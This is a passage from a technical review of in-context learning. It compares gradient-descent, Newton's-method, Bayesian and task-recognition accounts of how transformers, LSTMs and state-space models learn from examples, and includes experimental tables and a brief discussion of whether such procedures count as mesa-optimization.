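| CB | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

For attention outputs, the untrained network's similarity scores are at least as high as the trained network's on four of the five datasets. For attention weights, the trained network scores higher on three, so the untrained control does not account for all of the similarity, though all the scores are low.

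Deutch and colleagues also give a reason to expect a mismatch. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on gradients from all the layers after it, but in a forward pass a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. When they fine-tuned each layer on its own prediction of the next token, average similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.17 for attention outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for attention weights. They stress that their results count against the idea that a model fine-tunes itself, but not against the idea that it runs gradient descent on a shallow inner model, as the regression studies describe.

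In a more recent comparison that avoids fine-tuning, *The Alchemy of Thought*, Narnoli and Surdeanu (2026) gave the same examples to three language models and two simple classifiers. The classifiers were logistic regression, which gradient descent can fit, and nearest neighbours, which takes a vote among the most similar examples. The language models agreed slightly more often with nearest neighbours. But the researchers had picked examples that resembled each test sentence, and the two classifiers perform almost identically on such examples, so the comparison can hardly separate them. When the examples were less relevant, the language models often did much better than both classifiers. On one sentiment dataset with ten examples, they scored 90% to 93%, against 72% and 73% for the classifiers, probably because they had already learned the task.

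### Context as a change of weights

Another line of work makes the link between context and weight updates exact, and it applies to real language models. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an MLP whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query alone, and a_C its output when the context is present. With the context, the MLP computes Wa_C. It would compute the same thing without the context if its weights changed as follows:

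(W + ΔW)a = Wa_C, where ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

This works because aᵀa equals ‖a‖². ΔW is the smallest change that has this effect. As more tokens arrive, the successive changes take the form of online gradient descent.

The result holds for any weights, including random ones before training, and for recurrent or state-space layers in place of attention. It is therefore poor evidence of learned optimization. Dherin and colleagues point out that the gradient-descent form follows from algebra. Any sequence of changes Gᵢ to a matrix W can be written as gradient descent with step size h on the losses −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h. These losses have no minimum and include no prediction error.

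Their experiments were meant to provide evidence that the algebra cannot. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit weight changes closely followed the steps of real fine-tuning, in direction and in how fast they reduced the test loss. The researchers then replaced attention with a recurrent layer of similar size. With attention, each new example changed the implicit weights less than the one before, while with the recurrent layer the changes stayed erratic. The researchers take this to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But softmax attention computes an average, and one more token usually changes an average of n tokens by about 1/n, so the changes might shrink regardless of what the network had learned. Testing an untrained network would help to settle this.

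*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the sequence and to later layers. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to current designs. Goldwaser and colleagues removed the prompt from Gemma 3 and Falcon models, changed the weights to compensate, and obtained almost exactly the same output probabilities. But their algorithm has to run the model with the prompt before it can find the new weights, and it repeats this for every token. They also note that infinitely many other weight changes would give the same output. The equivalence is real, but it doesn't show how the model arrives at its answer.

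### Bayesian prediction

The Bayesian account explains in-context learning without mentioning optimization. A network that has met many tasks c in training predicts best if it weights each task by its probability given the examples:

p(y | x, examples) = Σ_c p(y | x, c) p(c | examples)

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies this idea to large language models, treating the prompt as evidence about hidden concepts.

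On the standard regression test, the Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts are often indistinguishable. When the rules and noise both follow bell curves, the formula above is ridge regression, and gradient descent on the ridge loss converges to the same answer. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) discusses a proposal that larger transformers look more Bayesian simply because they have room for more gradient steps. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) distinguishes accounts of which strategy a network follows from accounts of how it implements that strategy. The two accounts can both be true, since Bayesian prediction describes the strategy and gradient descent describes the implementation.

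The gradient-descent and Bayesian accounts make different predictions in some cases. A network that takes only a few gradient steps should fall short of the Bayesian answer. In the worked example, one gradient step predicts 0.75, while the Bayesian answer, ridge regression with λ = 1, is 0.8. A single linear attention layer also predicts 0.75.

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) trained a transformer on a mixture of two families of rules, one linear in x and the other linear in tanh(x), a function that flattens large values. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent on one linear model, would fit the second family badly. The transformer's predictions instead followed the Bayesian mixture of both, and after three or four examples they were about as good as those of a predictor that was given the family in advance. This rules out the simplest optimizer, but not one that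 fits both models and weights each by how well it fits.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a requirement that applies whenever the order of the data carries no information. A Bayesian learner's prediction should not change, on average, if the learner first generates some extra data from its own predictions. The coin formula of the earlier section shows why. After three heads in four tosses, the probability of heads is 4/6. If the learner imagines one more toss, the probability becomes 5/7 after heads and 4/7 after tails, and the average is

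(4/6)(5/7) + (2/6)(4/7) = 4/6

Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 violated this requirement in some settings. Their predictions were stable over short runs of generated data but drifted over longer ones. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. The result does not favour gradient descent, because the delta rule passes the same test on average. When a learner generates answers from its own predictions, its expected error is zero. The models may also have treated the order of the data as meaningful, as it is in ordinary text. A Bayesian learner that expected the coin to change over time would fail the test too.

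The Bayesian account therefore remains an approximation for language models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) similarly concludes that small transformers can match exact Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks, but that no theorem extends this result to arbitrary natural-language prompts.

### Recognising a task

A simpler possibility is that the network uses the examples only to identify which task to perform, out of those it has already learned. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated this task recognition from task learning by changing the labels in the prompt. With random labels, the network can still recognize a task such as judging the sentiment of film reviews, but there is no correct mapping from inputs to labels to learn. When the labels are arbitrary symbols, reassigned for every prompt, the network has to learn the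 mapping from the examples.

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. With random labels, even models with 350 million weights beat chance, by about 10 percentage points for GPT-3 and 5 for OPT, but larger models and more examples brought little improvement. With arbitrary symbols as labels, small models did poorly, while large ones improved steadily as the number of examples grew. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well as they did with the correct natural labels. So recognition, at least in the sense of applying a familiar task with its familiar labels, cannot explain everything that large models do. They concede that the models might still be relating the new patterns to concepts from pretraining, which would be an advanced form of recognition.

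Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two abilities compete during pretraining and that stronger competition goes with worse in-context learning.

The distinction is clear when the network has learned a short list of tasks and the experimenter presents one that is not on it. It disappears when the learned tasks form a continuum. If a network has learned every linear rule, recognising the right one means estimating its coefficients, w, which is regression. The transformer that Garg and colleagues trained is too accurate to be choosing among stored rules, but its accuracy doesn't show how it estimates w. Whether a network stores a list or learns a general method depends largely on how varied its training tasks were.

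### Strict and broad definitions

Even if a language model fits a regression in its forward pass, sceptics could deny that this is mesa-optimization. The definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires a search through options and an explicit objective. A strict reading seems to exclude a stack of linear attention layers, because the stack never compares candidate rules and computes corrections derived from the loss's gradient without computing the loss itself. It also takes as many steps as it has layers, however hard the problem is.

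*In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) makes the difficulty concrete. The paper constructs a transformer with linear attention that approximates the exact formula for least squares in a simple regression problem. For a line through the origin, that formula is

w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ²

A network that evaluates this formula gives the same answer as one that runs many steps of gradient descent, but it doesn't search. If both networks count as optimizers, the term "optimizer" covers any computation whose result happens to minimise something. If only the gradient-descent network counts, a network's answers alone don't show whether it is an optimizer.

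The best argument for the broad definition is consistency. Hubinger and colleagues count ordinary training by gradient descent as optimization, though it too follows a gradient for a limited number of steps without comparing alternatives. If training is a search through possible weights, then several such steps inside a forward pass are a shorter search. The inner objective can also go wrong in a mild version of the way Hubinger and colleagues feared. For example, some of the networks von Oswald and colleagues studied paired each answer with the unrelated input after it.

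A sceptic can accept all this and still see no danger in it. The worry about inner optimization is mainly about systems that can plan far ahead. These procedures optimize only how well some numbers fit one input sequence, which never involves predicting how people or machines would respond to an action.

Some alignment researchers expect that dangerous optimization, if it arises, will come from stacks of learned heuristics that borrow pieces of various search procedures. It would have no separate search module and would not resemble a regression solver or a textbook search algorithm. They compare it to a chess grandmaster with one second per move, who plays well because of years of analysis but does little or no analysis in that second. A network without loops would need a new copy of a search step in every layer that runs it, which wastes weights. These researchers therefore predict that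 a language model uses different circuits for chess and for Go, although one search algorithm could play both.

If they are right, optimization comes in degrees, and toy solvers are a poor guide to what it will look like in large models. But their argument depends on the architecture. They say it would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence, and a model that writes out its reasoning already has a loop, because each token it writes becomes input to the next forward pass. Evidence that some trained networks plan also counts against the more extreme versions of the prediction. The regression results show that training can produce a procedure that reduces an error over several steps when the task rewards it, but not that training would produce one with goals in the outside world.

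### What a detection test has to show

The disputes over language models and over Bayesian prediction have lasted partly because most of the evidence concerns outputs. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (Liu, Grogan and colleagues, 2025) says the case for optimization algorithms in transformers rests on two observations. Simplified transformers can implement such algorithms exactly, and the errors of standard transformers fall in a similar way to those of the algorithms. The first observation is about what simplified transformers can do, and the second is a match between outputs.

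A match between a transformer's outputs and those of gradient descent is most informative on inputs unlike those in training. Liu and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on least-squares problems and then made the hidden rules ten times larger. Gradient descent from zero would make predictions and errors ten times as large, so its squared error would grow by a factor of 100, but the transformer's grew by a factor of 10⁸. Adding layers reduced the squared error only to around 10⁻⁸, with little difference between 32 and 64 layers, whereas gradient descent would have kept reducing it to the limits of the computer's arithmetic.

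Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) found the same kind of failure with polynomials in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. For straight lines with coefficients between −1 and 1, the range used in training, their transformer's squared error was 0.000009. It rose to 0.62 when the coefficients ranged from −3 to 3, and to 27 for −10 to 10, while least squares stayed exact. One cause was the final normalisation step, which limits how large a prediction can be, but a network trained without that step also failed.

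These networks are clearly not running textbook gradient descent or least squares, but they might be running an approximate optimizer whose parts work only within the range of the training data. By contrast, the single linear attention layer that von Oswald and colleagues studied matched gradient descent on unfamiliar inputs.

**Matching intermediate steps.** If a network improves a fitted rule layer by layer, researchers should be able to recover the successive versions of that rule, or the errors they leave, from its activations in the order the algorithm predicts. The match should be better than in an untrained network. Researchers can read the algorithm directly from the weights of very simple layers, but the regression studies of deeper networks either use probes or don't examine the internals.

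The remaining step is to change an intermediate result and check that the later layers respond as the algorithm would. In the two-layer construction of von Oswald and colleagues, the second example in the worked problem has a remaining error of 1 after the first layer. If an experimenter changes this error to 2, the second layer should change its prediction for the query from 1 to 1.25. A network that happened to contain the same number but computed its answer elsewhere would not respond this way.

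The regression studies nearly always show matching outputs and sometimes matching intermediate steps. Their interventions are usually coarser, such as averaging trained and handmade weights, replacing a softmax layer with a linear one, or deleting neurons. These interventions show that a simpler mechanism would be enough to produce the network's behaviour, but they rarely test whether each step uses the previous step's result. For language models, the comparisons with fine-tuning and with simple classifiers do not even show matching outputs.

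To show that a network is an optimizer in the strict sense, researchers would also need to find where it represents its options and its objective, and then show that altering the objective changes which option it chooses. Regression can't provide that evidence about plans, because a network that only predicts y has no plans to choose between.

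## Does the architecture decide which algorithm is learned?

When researchers train a deep transformer and an LSTM on the same regression problems, the transformer's predictions resemble those of a method much faster than gradient descent, while the LSTM's resemble those of online gradient descent. But the two networks differ in memory, size and how they use their depth, so this comparison can't show which difference is responsible. Comparisons of networks with one or two layers, where less varies, help to separate the causes.

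### Newton's method in a transformer

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, repeated Garg and colleagues' experiment with a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer, 20-dimensional inputs and up to 40 examples. To see how fast the predictions improve from layer to layer, they froze the network and trained a separate linear readout on each layer's activations to predict the answers. This gave them twelve sets of predictions to compare with successive iterations of known algorithms.

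One of these algorithms is an iterative form of Newton's method. Least squares requires the inverse of the matrix S = XᵀX, and the method starts from a rough guess M₀ and improves it:

Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, with wₖ = MₖXᵀy

If S is a single number s, a guess m has an error of 1 − ms, and each iteration of Newton's method squares that error, so 0.1 becomes 0.01 and then 0.0001. Each gradient descent step only multiplies the error by a fixed factor. If M₀ is the step size times the identity matrix, k iterations of Newton's method give exactly the same w as 2ᵏ gradient steps. In the worked example, with a step size of 0.25, the first iteration gives (1.6875, 1), the same as two gradient steps, and the second gives the same result as four. Fu and colleagues start from a multiple of S instead, but each iteration still squares the error. Newton's method is called a second-order method because it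 uses the curvature of the loss (here S) as well as its slope, while gradient descent is a first-order method that uses only the slope.

The researchers measured the similarity of two procedures in two ways. For the first, they listed each procedure's errors after one example, after two, and so on, and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional. For the second, they used each procedure's predictions on many queries to infer the w behind them, as Akyürek and colleagues did, and compared the directions of the two w's. For every layer, they then looked for the number of iterations that gave the best match.

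By the first measure, the third layer best matched two iterations of Newton's method, the fifth layer eight, the seventh 14 and the ninth 20, so each of these middle layers corresponded to about three iterations. The last few layers added little, because by then the predictions were almost those of least squares. Gradient descent could also match the later layers fairly well, but the number of steps it needed grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. The w's inferred from the first two layers' readouts had almost no similarity to those of any algorithm, perhaps because these layers were still pairing inputs with their answers.

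The two methods were easier to tell apart on harder data. Fu and colleagues drew inputs whose variance was 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half, which gives a condition number (the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest) of 100. Gradient descent then needed about 2,000 steps to converge, but the transformer still closely matched 21 iterations of Newton's method. The directions also differed in every sequence, so the network had to correct for the curvature of each new set of examples and could not rely on step sizes stored in its weights, like those that Ahn and colleagues found.

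In Fu and colleagues' experiments, the transformer's layers matched BFGS, which estimates curvature from successive gradients, as regularly as they matched Newton's method. The conjugate gradient method, which MesaNet uses, converged more slowly than the transformer did. The results therefore point to a family of algorithms, and Fu and colleagues do not claim that the transformer runs Newton's method in particular.

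The known construction doesn't explain the trained network either. Fu and colleagues prove that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k iterations, using three layers to prepare the data and five to read out the answer. At that rate, 21 iterations would take 29 layers, but the trained network has only 12. The construction also assumes that every token can attend to all others, including later ones, and replaces the softmax with ReLU. One prediction of the theory did hold, that layer width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of input dimensions. Networks with 32 or 64 hidden units per token could match least squares on the 20-dimensional problem, but smaller ones could not.

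This account is closer to the gradient-descent account than it first appears. Gradient descent is slow because k steps produce only about the k-th power of S, whereas k Newton iterations produce a power of about 2ᵏ⁺¹. But GD++, the variant von Oswald and colleagues found in deep linear transformers, also transforms the inputs at every layer, replacing each x with (I − γS)x. The next layer then works with (I − γS)S(I − γS), which contains the third power of S, and the layer after that works with a matrix containing the ninth. Fu and colleagues acknowledge later work by Vladymyrov and colleagues, who found that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method in this way and converge as fast. On this view, a stack of attention layers implements a second-order method when it updates the inputs as well as the remaining errors.

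The transformer matches Newton's method in its outputs and layer-by-layer progress, but nobody changed an intermediate result to see whether later layers would respond as Newton's method does. The learned method is probably only an approximation, since the similar transformer that Liu and colleagues tested failed on unusually large hidden rules.

### Online learning in an LSTM

Fu and colleagues trained a ten-layer LSTM on the same problems. It learned in context, but its error was much higher, about that of Newton's method after five iterations. The table shows how similar each network's errors are to those of three algorithms.

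| Algorithm | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's method | 0.991 | 0.920 |
| Gradient descent | 0.957 | 0.916 |
| Online gradient descent | 0.806 | 0.954 |

The online method in this comparison is the delta rule, with the step size that fits the newest example exactly.

The table alone is weak evidence that the LSTM uses online gradient descent, because 0.954 is slightly less than the transformer's similarity to gradient descent, which Fu and colleagues reject as an account of the transformer. Two further tests give stronger evidence. In one, they tested each network on an example it had seen some steps earlier. The LSTM was more accurate on recent examples than on early ones, as online gradient descent is. Five iterations of Newton's method, which have about the same overall error, treat early and recent examples alike. In the other test, they trained a readout on every layer of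 the LSTM, and the first layer's predictions were as good as the tenth's, so the LSTM seems to do all its computation in one layer.

The comparison was uneven. The LSTM had 5.3 million weights and the transformer 9.5 million, and Fu and colleagues trained both with settings that Garg and colleagues had chosen for transformers. Lee and colleagues found that recurrent networks can be sensitive to such settings. Fu and colleagues report that larger LSTMs did not do substantially better in preliminary tests, so size is an unlikely explanation for the difference in results, but the training settings could still explain it.

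They suggest that the LSTM has to learn more or less online because its memory is limited, while attention can go back to every example. Limited memory is not a sufficient explanation, because least squares needs only two summaries, XᵀX and Xᵀy, which MesaNet keeps in a memory of fixed size. For 20 dimensions, they contain 210 and 20 distinct numbers. If the LSTM's ten layers are equally wide, its 5.3 million weights imply about 256 units per layer, so a single layer has room for all 230 numbers. But the LSTM would also have to use its gates to compute products of inputs and then solve the regression, which it apparently doesn't learn to do in training.

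Recurrence doesn't prevent a network from using its depth either, since stacked GRIL layers took several gradient steps. But Tian and colleagues designed GRIL to do this, whereas an LSTM would have to discover the same operations in training. The LSTM's failure seems to reflect what it tends to learn more than what it can compute, although Fu and colleagues did not test this.

### How a single layer weights the examples

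Much of the difference disappears when the networks have only one layer. Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, compared linear attention with H3, a state-space model that came before Mamba. They prove that both layers have the same minimum loss on the standard regression test, equal to the loss after one preconditioned gradient step. In their experiments, trained layers of both kinds reached this loss in the best of 20 runs.

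H3 did better than linear attention under two changes to the training setup. In one experiment, a single network was scored on its predictions after every example, not just the last. In another, the hidden rule drifted gradually over the sequence. After the first kind of training, H3 also coped better with longer sequences. Its advantage comes from a learned filter that weights each example by its distance from the query, whereas linear attention weights all examples equally. If only the final prediction counts and the examples are interchangeable, equal weights are best, so the filter doesn't help.

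Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, turn this difference into a general theory. They write the rule that a layer has fitted by step t as a weighted sum of the products of inputs and answers:

ŵₜ = Σₛ Kₜₛ xₛyₛ

They call the weights K the aggregation kernel. The best possible predictor sets K to the inverse matrix from ridge regression. It gives all examples the same weight, which shrinks as examples accumulate, to roughly 1/10 after ten examples and 1/100 after a hundred. A single layer of linear attention, or of a state-space model with a fixed rate of forgetting, cannot adjust its weights this way, because the weight it gives an example can depend only on how many steps ago the example came.

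Such a layer has to compromise. If its weights suit long sequences, its early predictions are far too small, and if they suit short ones, its later predictions rest on too few examples. Arda and colleagues measure the cost by cumulative regret, which is the layer's total extra squared error over T steps compared with the best possible predictor. They find the best compromise for each architecture:

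- Linear attention gives equal weights of about 1/L to the last L examples and ignores the rest. The best L grows only with the square root of T.
- The state-space layer multiplies the weight of an example by a constant α, slightly less than one, at every further step.

The second solution is better. The state-space layer's regret is ζ√T for long sequences, and no kernel that depends only on distance can do better than that. The regret of linear attention is (2/√3)ζ̄√T. With standardised inputs, λᵢ for the variance of the hidden rule along direction i, σ² for the variance of the noise and vᵢ = λᵢ + Σⱼλⱼ + σ², the constants are

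ζ = Σᵢ √(λᵢvᵢ) and ζ̄ = √(Σᵢλᵢ · Σᵢvᵢ)

The factor 2/√3, about 1.15, comes from linear attention weighting examples equally. ζ̄ is never smaller than ζ, and the two can differ because the state-space layer can forget at a different rate in each direction, while attention has one window for all of them. In a test problem from Arda and colleagues, the hidden rule has variances of 1 and 4 in its two directions and the noise has a variance of 1. For this problem, the formulas predict that linear attention has about 19% more regret than the state-space layer and that its best window for 512 steps is 72 examples.

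Forgetting helps even though the hidden rule never changes and no example goes out of date, because the layer cannot adjust its sum for the number of examples so far. A layer that divided its sum by that number would not need to forget, and softmax attention does something similar when it normalises its weights. Arda and colleagues show that normalisation and extra depth let both kinds of network overcome the limit. The result also makes the fixed forgetting in Jiang and colleagues' proof for Mamba look more reasonable. Forgetting hurts a single prediction at the end of the sequence, but for predictions at every step, some forgetting is the best that such a layer can do.

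Gates make the weights depend on the content of the sequence. Li, Tarzanagh and colleagues (2025), in *Gating is Weighting*, study gated linear attention, a family that includes simplified forms of Mamba-2 and several other recent models. Its update is

Wₜ = Gₜ ⊙ Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

where the network computes the gates Gₜ from the current token. In the simplest case every entry of Gₜ is the same number gₜ. By the time the query arrives, later gates have multiplied example i's contribution by

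ωᵢ = gᵢ₊₁ gᵢ₊₂ ⋯ gₙ₊₁

One layer can therefore take one preconditioned gradient step on a regression loss that gives example i the weight ωᵢ. In the worked example, if the second token's gate is 0.5 and the query's gate is 1, the first example counts half, and the layer stores (4, 3) where plain linear attention would store (5, 3). Several layers can take several such steps, with small corrections because each token has access only to earlier ones. Li and colleagues point out that this restriction also affects ordinary attention. Earlier theoretical work found that it makes a transformer converge somewhat like online gradient descent, so this tendency is not unique to recurrent networks.

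Weighting examples is useful when some are irrelevant. Li and colleagues build prompts from several regression tasks, each related to the query's task to a different degree, and put a marker after each task. For independent tasks of equal length with standardised inputs, the best weight on an example is proportional to the correlation between its task and the query's. Gates between 0 and 1 can only shrink what the layer has already stored, so a layer with a single gate per token can never give an earlier task more weight than a later one. When the earlier of two tasks was more relevant, this layer fell short of the optimum after training. A layer with separate gates for different dimensions reached the optimum because it can store the tasks separately. Removing the markers made the single-gate layer perform worse even when the later task was more relevant.

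This account describes the best weights within a restricted form of the layer but does not prove that training finds them. It also explains little about the kind of algorithm learned, because gates change how much each example counts, but each layer still takes only one gradient step. An update that corrects its own prediction error, such as the delta rule, requires a different change to the layer.

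### A test of preference

Arda and colleagues' kernels describe the best that very simple layers can do. Real transformers and Mamba-2 can do more because they have softmax, gates and normalisation, so Arda and colleagues tested whether the kernels still predict what these networks tend to learn.

The researchers used two tasks in which a network sees 128 noisy measurements of a quantity and has to estimate it after each one. In the first task, the quantity is constant. The best estimate is almost the plain average, so all measurements should count equally. In the second, the quantity drifts, and the best estimate is 0.9 times the previous estimate plus 0.1 times the new measurement, so a measurement's weight falls by a tenth with each step. They trained one-layer versions of both networks for 450 updates, using 20 random seeds. The table gives the networks' total squared error with their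 usual initialisation, relative to the error from always answering zero.

| Task | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant quantity | 0.0032 | 0.0061 |
| Drifting quantity | 0.0796 | 0.0186 |

Each network did worse on the task that suits the other. Mamba-2 had 1.9 times the transformer's error on the constant quantity, and the transformer had 4.3 times Mamba-2's error on the drifting one. The transformer had the lower error with 19 of the 20 seeds on the first task, and Mamba-2 did with all 20 on the second. When the researchers estimated how each network weighted past measurements, they found that the transformer's weights were too even on the drifting task and that Mamba-2 gave less weight to older measurements on the constant one.

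They then trained the same architectures from different initial weights. The transformer's attention started out favouring recent tokens, at half the rate the drifting task requires, and Mamba-2 started halfway towards a solution that computes the plain average. All weights could still change during training. This cut the transformer's error on the drifting task by 70.5% and Mamba-2's error on the constant task by 60.4%, even though one of the Mamba-2 runs failed to train. The transformer's error on the drifting task was then about 1.3 times that of Mamba-2 with its usual initial weights, and Mamba-2's error on the constant task was slightly lower than that of the transformer with its usual initial weights.

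Of the comparisons between attention and state-space models, this experiment most clearly separates what a network can compute from what it tends to learn. Both networks can compute both averages, but from their usual initialisations they find different ones first. This preference can be weak. Part of the apparent effect of the architecture comes from its customary initialisation, and training time matters too. In a run with two seeds and four times as many updates, the transformer also learned the decaying weights, though it kept its advantage on the constant quantity.

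The experiment has two limitations. The new starting points contained part of the answer, so the results show that training can keep and refine a solution, not that it would find one unaided. The task also involves averaging single numbers, so the choice is between two sets of weights rather than between algorithms such as Newton's method and gradient descent. Nobody has tried the same manipulation on Fu and colleagues' LSTM by starting it close to a solution that stores XᵀX.

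The drifting task is a simple case of filtering, which means estimating a hidden state that changes over time. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* contains a theorem about a harder case, in which the noise in successive measurements is correlated. Any method that treats this noise as independent has a larger error than the best filter, and the ratio of its error to the best filter's grows without limit as the correlation approaches one. The comparison with transformers again assumes that they ignore order, but the transformer that learned decaying weights after longer training evidently took order into account.

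### Delays and lookups

On some tasks, one architecture needs far more resources than the other to implement the same kind of algorithm. Arda and colleagues analyse two such tasks, in which each answer belongs to an input from earlier in the sequence. The network has to find that input before it can learn from the pair.

In the first task, every answer arrives a fixed number of steps after its input, for example 16. A state-space model can handle this delay with its short convolution, provided the convolution reaches back far enough, which leaves its recurrent state free to accumulate what it has learned. Attention needs one layer to fetch the delayed input and a second to learn from the pairs. To match the state-space model's regret, it also has to keep many past tokens in memory, and their number must grow at least as fast as the square root of the sequence length.

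To test this, Arda and colleagues had networks predict whether each of 30 options would pay out, with the results arriving 16 steps late. They scored the predictions from 0, for ignoring the past, to 1, for the best possible predictor. One-layer transformers stayed near 0. So did Mamba-2 with a convolution 16 tokens wide, which reaches back only 15 steps, but it began to learn when the convolution was 17 tokens wide. The smallest transformer that scored above 0.8 stored 25,697 numbers, counting both its weights and its memory of the sequence, which is 5.2 times as many as the 4,909 stored by the smallest such Mamba-2 model. On a related task with simpler statistics, the ratio was 2.2.

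In the second task, the distance to the relevant input varies, so the network has to find that input by its content. Each token carries one of R keys, and the answer depends on the last input with the same key. Softmax attention needs only about log R dimensions for its key vectors, because the softmax can pick out the best match even when they overlap a little. A state-space model has to store the latest input for every key, since any key could come next, so its state must grow almost in proportion to R. Linear attention of fixed depth fails at any width because it cannot select sharply enough.

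For each number of keys, the next table gives the smallest width at which two-layer networks scored at least 0.8. For Mamba-2, the width is the size of the recurrent state in each layer.

| Number of keys | Transformer | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 64 |
| 16 | 10 | 256 |
| 32 | 12 | 1,024 |
| 64 | 12 | 4,096 |
| 128 | 24 | not reached at 16,384 |

Mamba-2's state had to grow with the square of the number of keys, which is faster than the theory requires. Training probably explains part of the extra growth. With 128 keys, doubling the state from 8,192 to 16,384 lowered the best score from 0.28 to 0.19, even though the larger model could have left the additional entries unused.

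These experiments mainly test capability. Arda and colleagues report the best of several runs, and they helped the networks learn the solutions. They initialised the models to favour the correct distance in the delay task, and first trained them to pair each result with its source in the lookup task. Ordinary training would presumably find these solutions less often. The amount of state a procedure needs probably affects propensity too, because a procedure that needs thousands of state entries to work at all gives training little to build on in a small model.

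### Memory, depth and gating

Depth explains the transformer's speed better than attention does. By Li, Rawat and Oymak's formula, the best single layer of linear attention, given 40 noise-free examples in 20 dimensions, still has 34% of the squared error of always answering zero. One pass of online gradient descent leaves 13%, because with the step size that Fu and colleagues use, each example removes on average a twentieth of the remaining squared error. Garg and colleagues' deep transformer had 0.06%. A recurrent layer that corrects its errors can therefore beat a single linear attention layer, and the transformer's large advantage appears only when many layers build on one another. But adding layers is not enough, as the LSTM shows, because each layer has to pass on something the next can improve. Attention layers do this readily because they can update every stored example in place.

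Memory size affects the choice between batch and online regression less than Fu and colleagues suggest, because any state with room for about d²/2 numbers can hold what least squares requires. A recurrent network with less room would need a cruder method, probably an online one. Memory matters much more for lookups, because a table of unrelated facts can't be compressed into a short summary. An architecture that keeps every token can therefore use algorithms that summarise the inputs or ones that look them up, while one with a small state is pushed towards summarising.

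Gating has the narrowest effect of the three in these studies. It changes how much weight each example gets but does not turn a first-order method into a second-order one. But recurrent layers also need gates to perform the multiplications in a gradient step, and Zucchet and colleagues found that moving a gate could change the learned algorithm.

Memory, depth and gating together do not determine the algorithm, since the same architecture learned different weightings from different starting points, and different architectures reached the same loss when training rewarded only the last prediction. The architecture makes some algorithms easy to implement and puts some of them close to the usual starting point, while the data and the loss determine which are worth learning.

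To separate the effects of depth and attention more cleanly, researchers could apply Fu and colleagues' layer-by-layer measurement to 12-layer stacks of Mamba-2 or DeltaNet, with as many weights as the transformer and training settings tuned for each. If the predictions of those stacks also improved by several Newton iterations per layer, second-order methods would not be particular to attention. If they improved by only one gradient step per layer, or not at all, the result would support the view that attention favours the faster algorithm much more strongly than a comparison with one LSTM can.

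## Does a network learn in context when memorising would also work?

In most regression tests every sequence has a new hidden rule, so a network can succeed only by learning from the examples. But with ordinary data, a language model can complete "the capital of France is" either by copying the name from an earlier paragraph or by in-weight learning. In-weight learning means solving a task from what training stored in the weights and ignoring the examples in the input. Experiments where either method would work are the most direct evidence of a network's propensity to learn in context.

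### A baseline without the option to memorise

Lee and colleagues ran the widest comparison, with thirteen architectures. These included the plain recurrent network that came before the LSTM, the LSTM itself, the GRU, S4, H3 and Mamba. They also included two transformers, GPT-2 and Llama 2, and two convolutional networks, LightConv and DynamicConv, which mix each token with a fixed window of neighbours. The other three were Hyena, which combines gates with very long convolutions, and RetNet and RWKV, which are related to linear attention. The researchers trained every network from scratch, so the names refer only to the designs.

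The first experiments used small networks, of about half a million weights at most, and three tasks in which memorising cannot help: linear regression, recall of paired symbols, and classifying points into clusters whose positions change with every sequence. At the easiest of three difficulty levels, every architecture learned all three tasks. The table shows results at the hardest level, averaged over all training runs, after the network has seen 31 examples. Always answering zero gives a regression error of about 20, and guessing gives a classification accuracy of 0.125. Recall accuracy seems to have a ceiling of about 0.8, because the symbol being tested has sometimes not appeared yet.

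| Architecture | Regression error | Recall accuracy | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| RetNet | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| GPT-2 | 1.48 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Mamba | 2.55 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| H3 | 3.01 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Hyena | 3.44 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| RWKV | 4.37 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| S4 | 10.12 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| GRU | 13.52 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| LSTM | 13.79 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
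| Plain recurrent network | 15.94 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| DynamicConv | 18.63 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| LightConv | 19.00 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Tuning changes these figures a lot. The LSTM's best run had a regression error of 4.4 and the GRU's had 4.9, each about a third of that network's average. These errors are still far higher than those of the best Llama 2, RetNet and Mamba runs, which were between 0.01 and 0.03, about as good as ridge regression.

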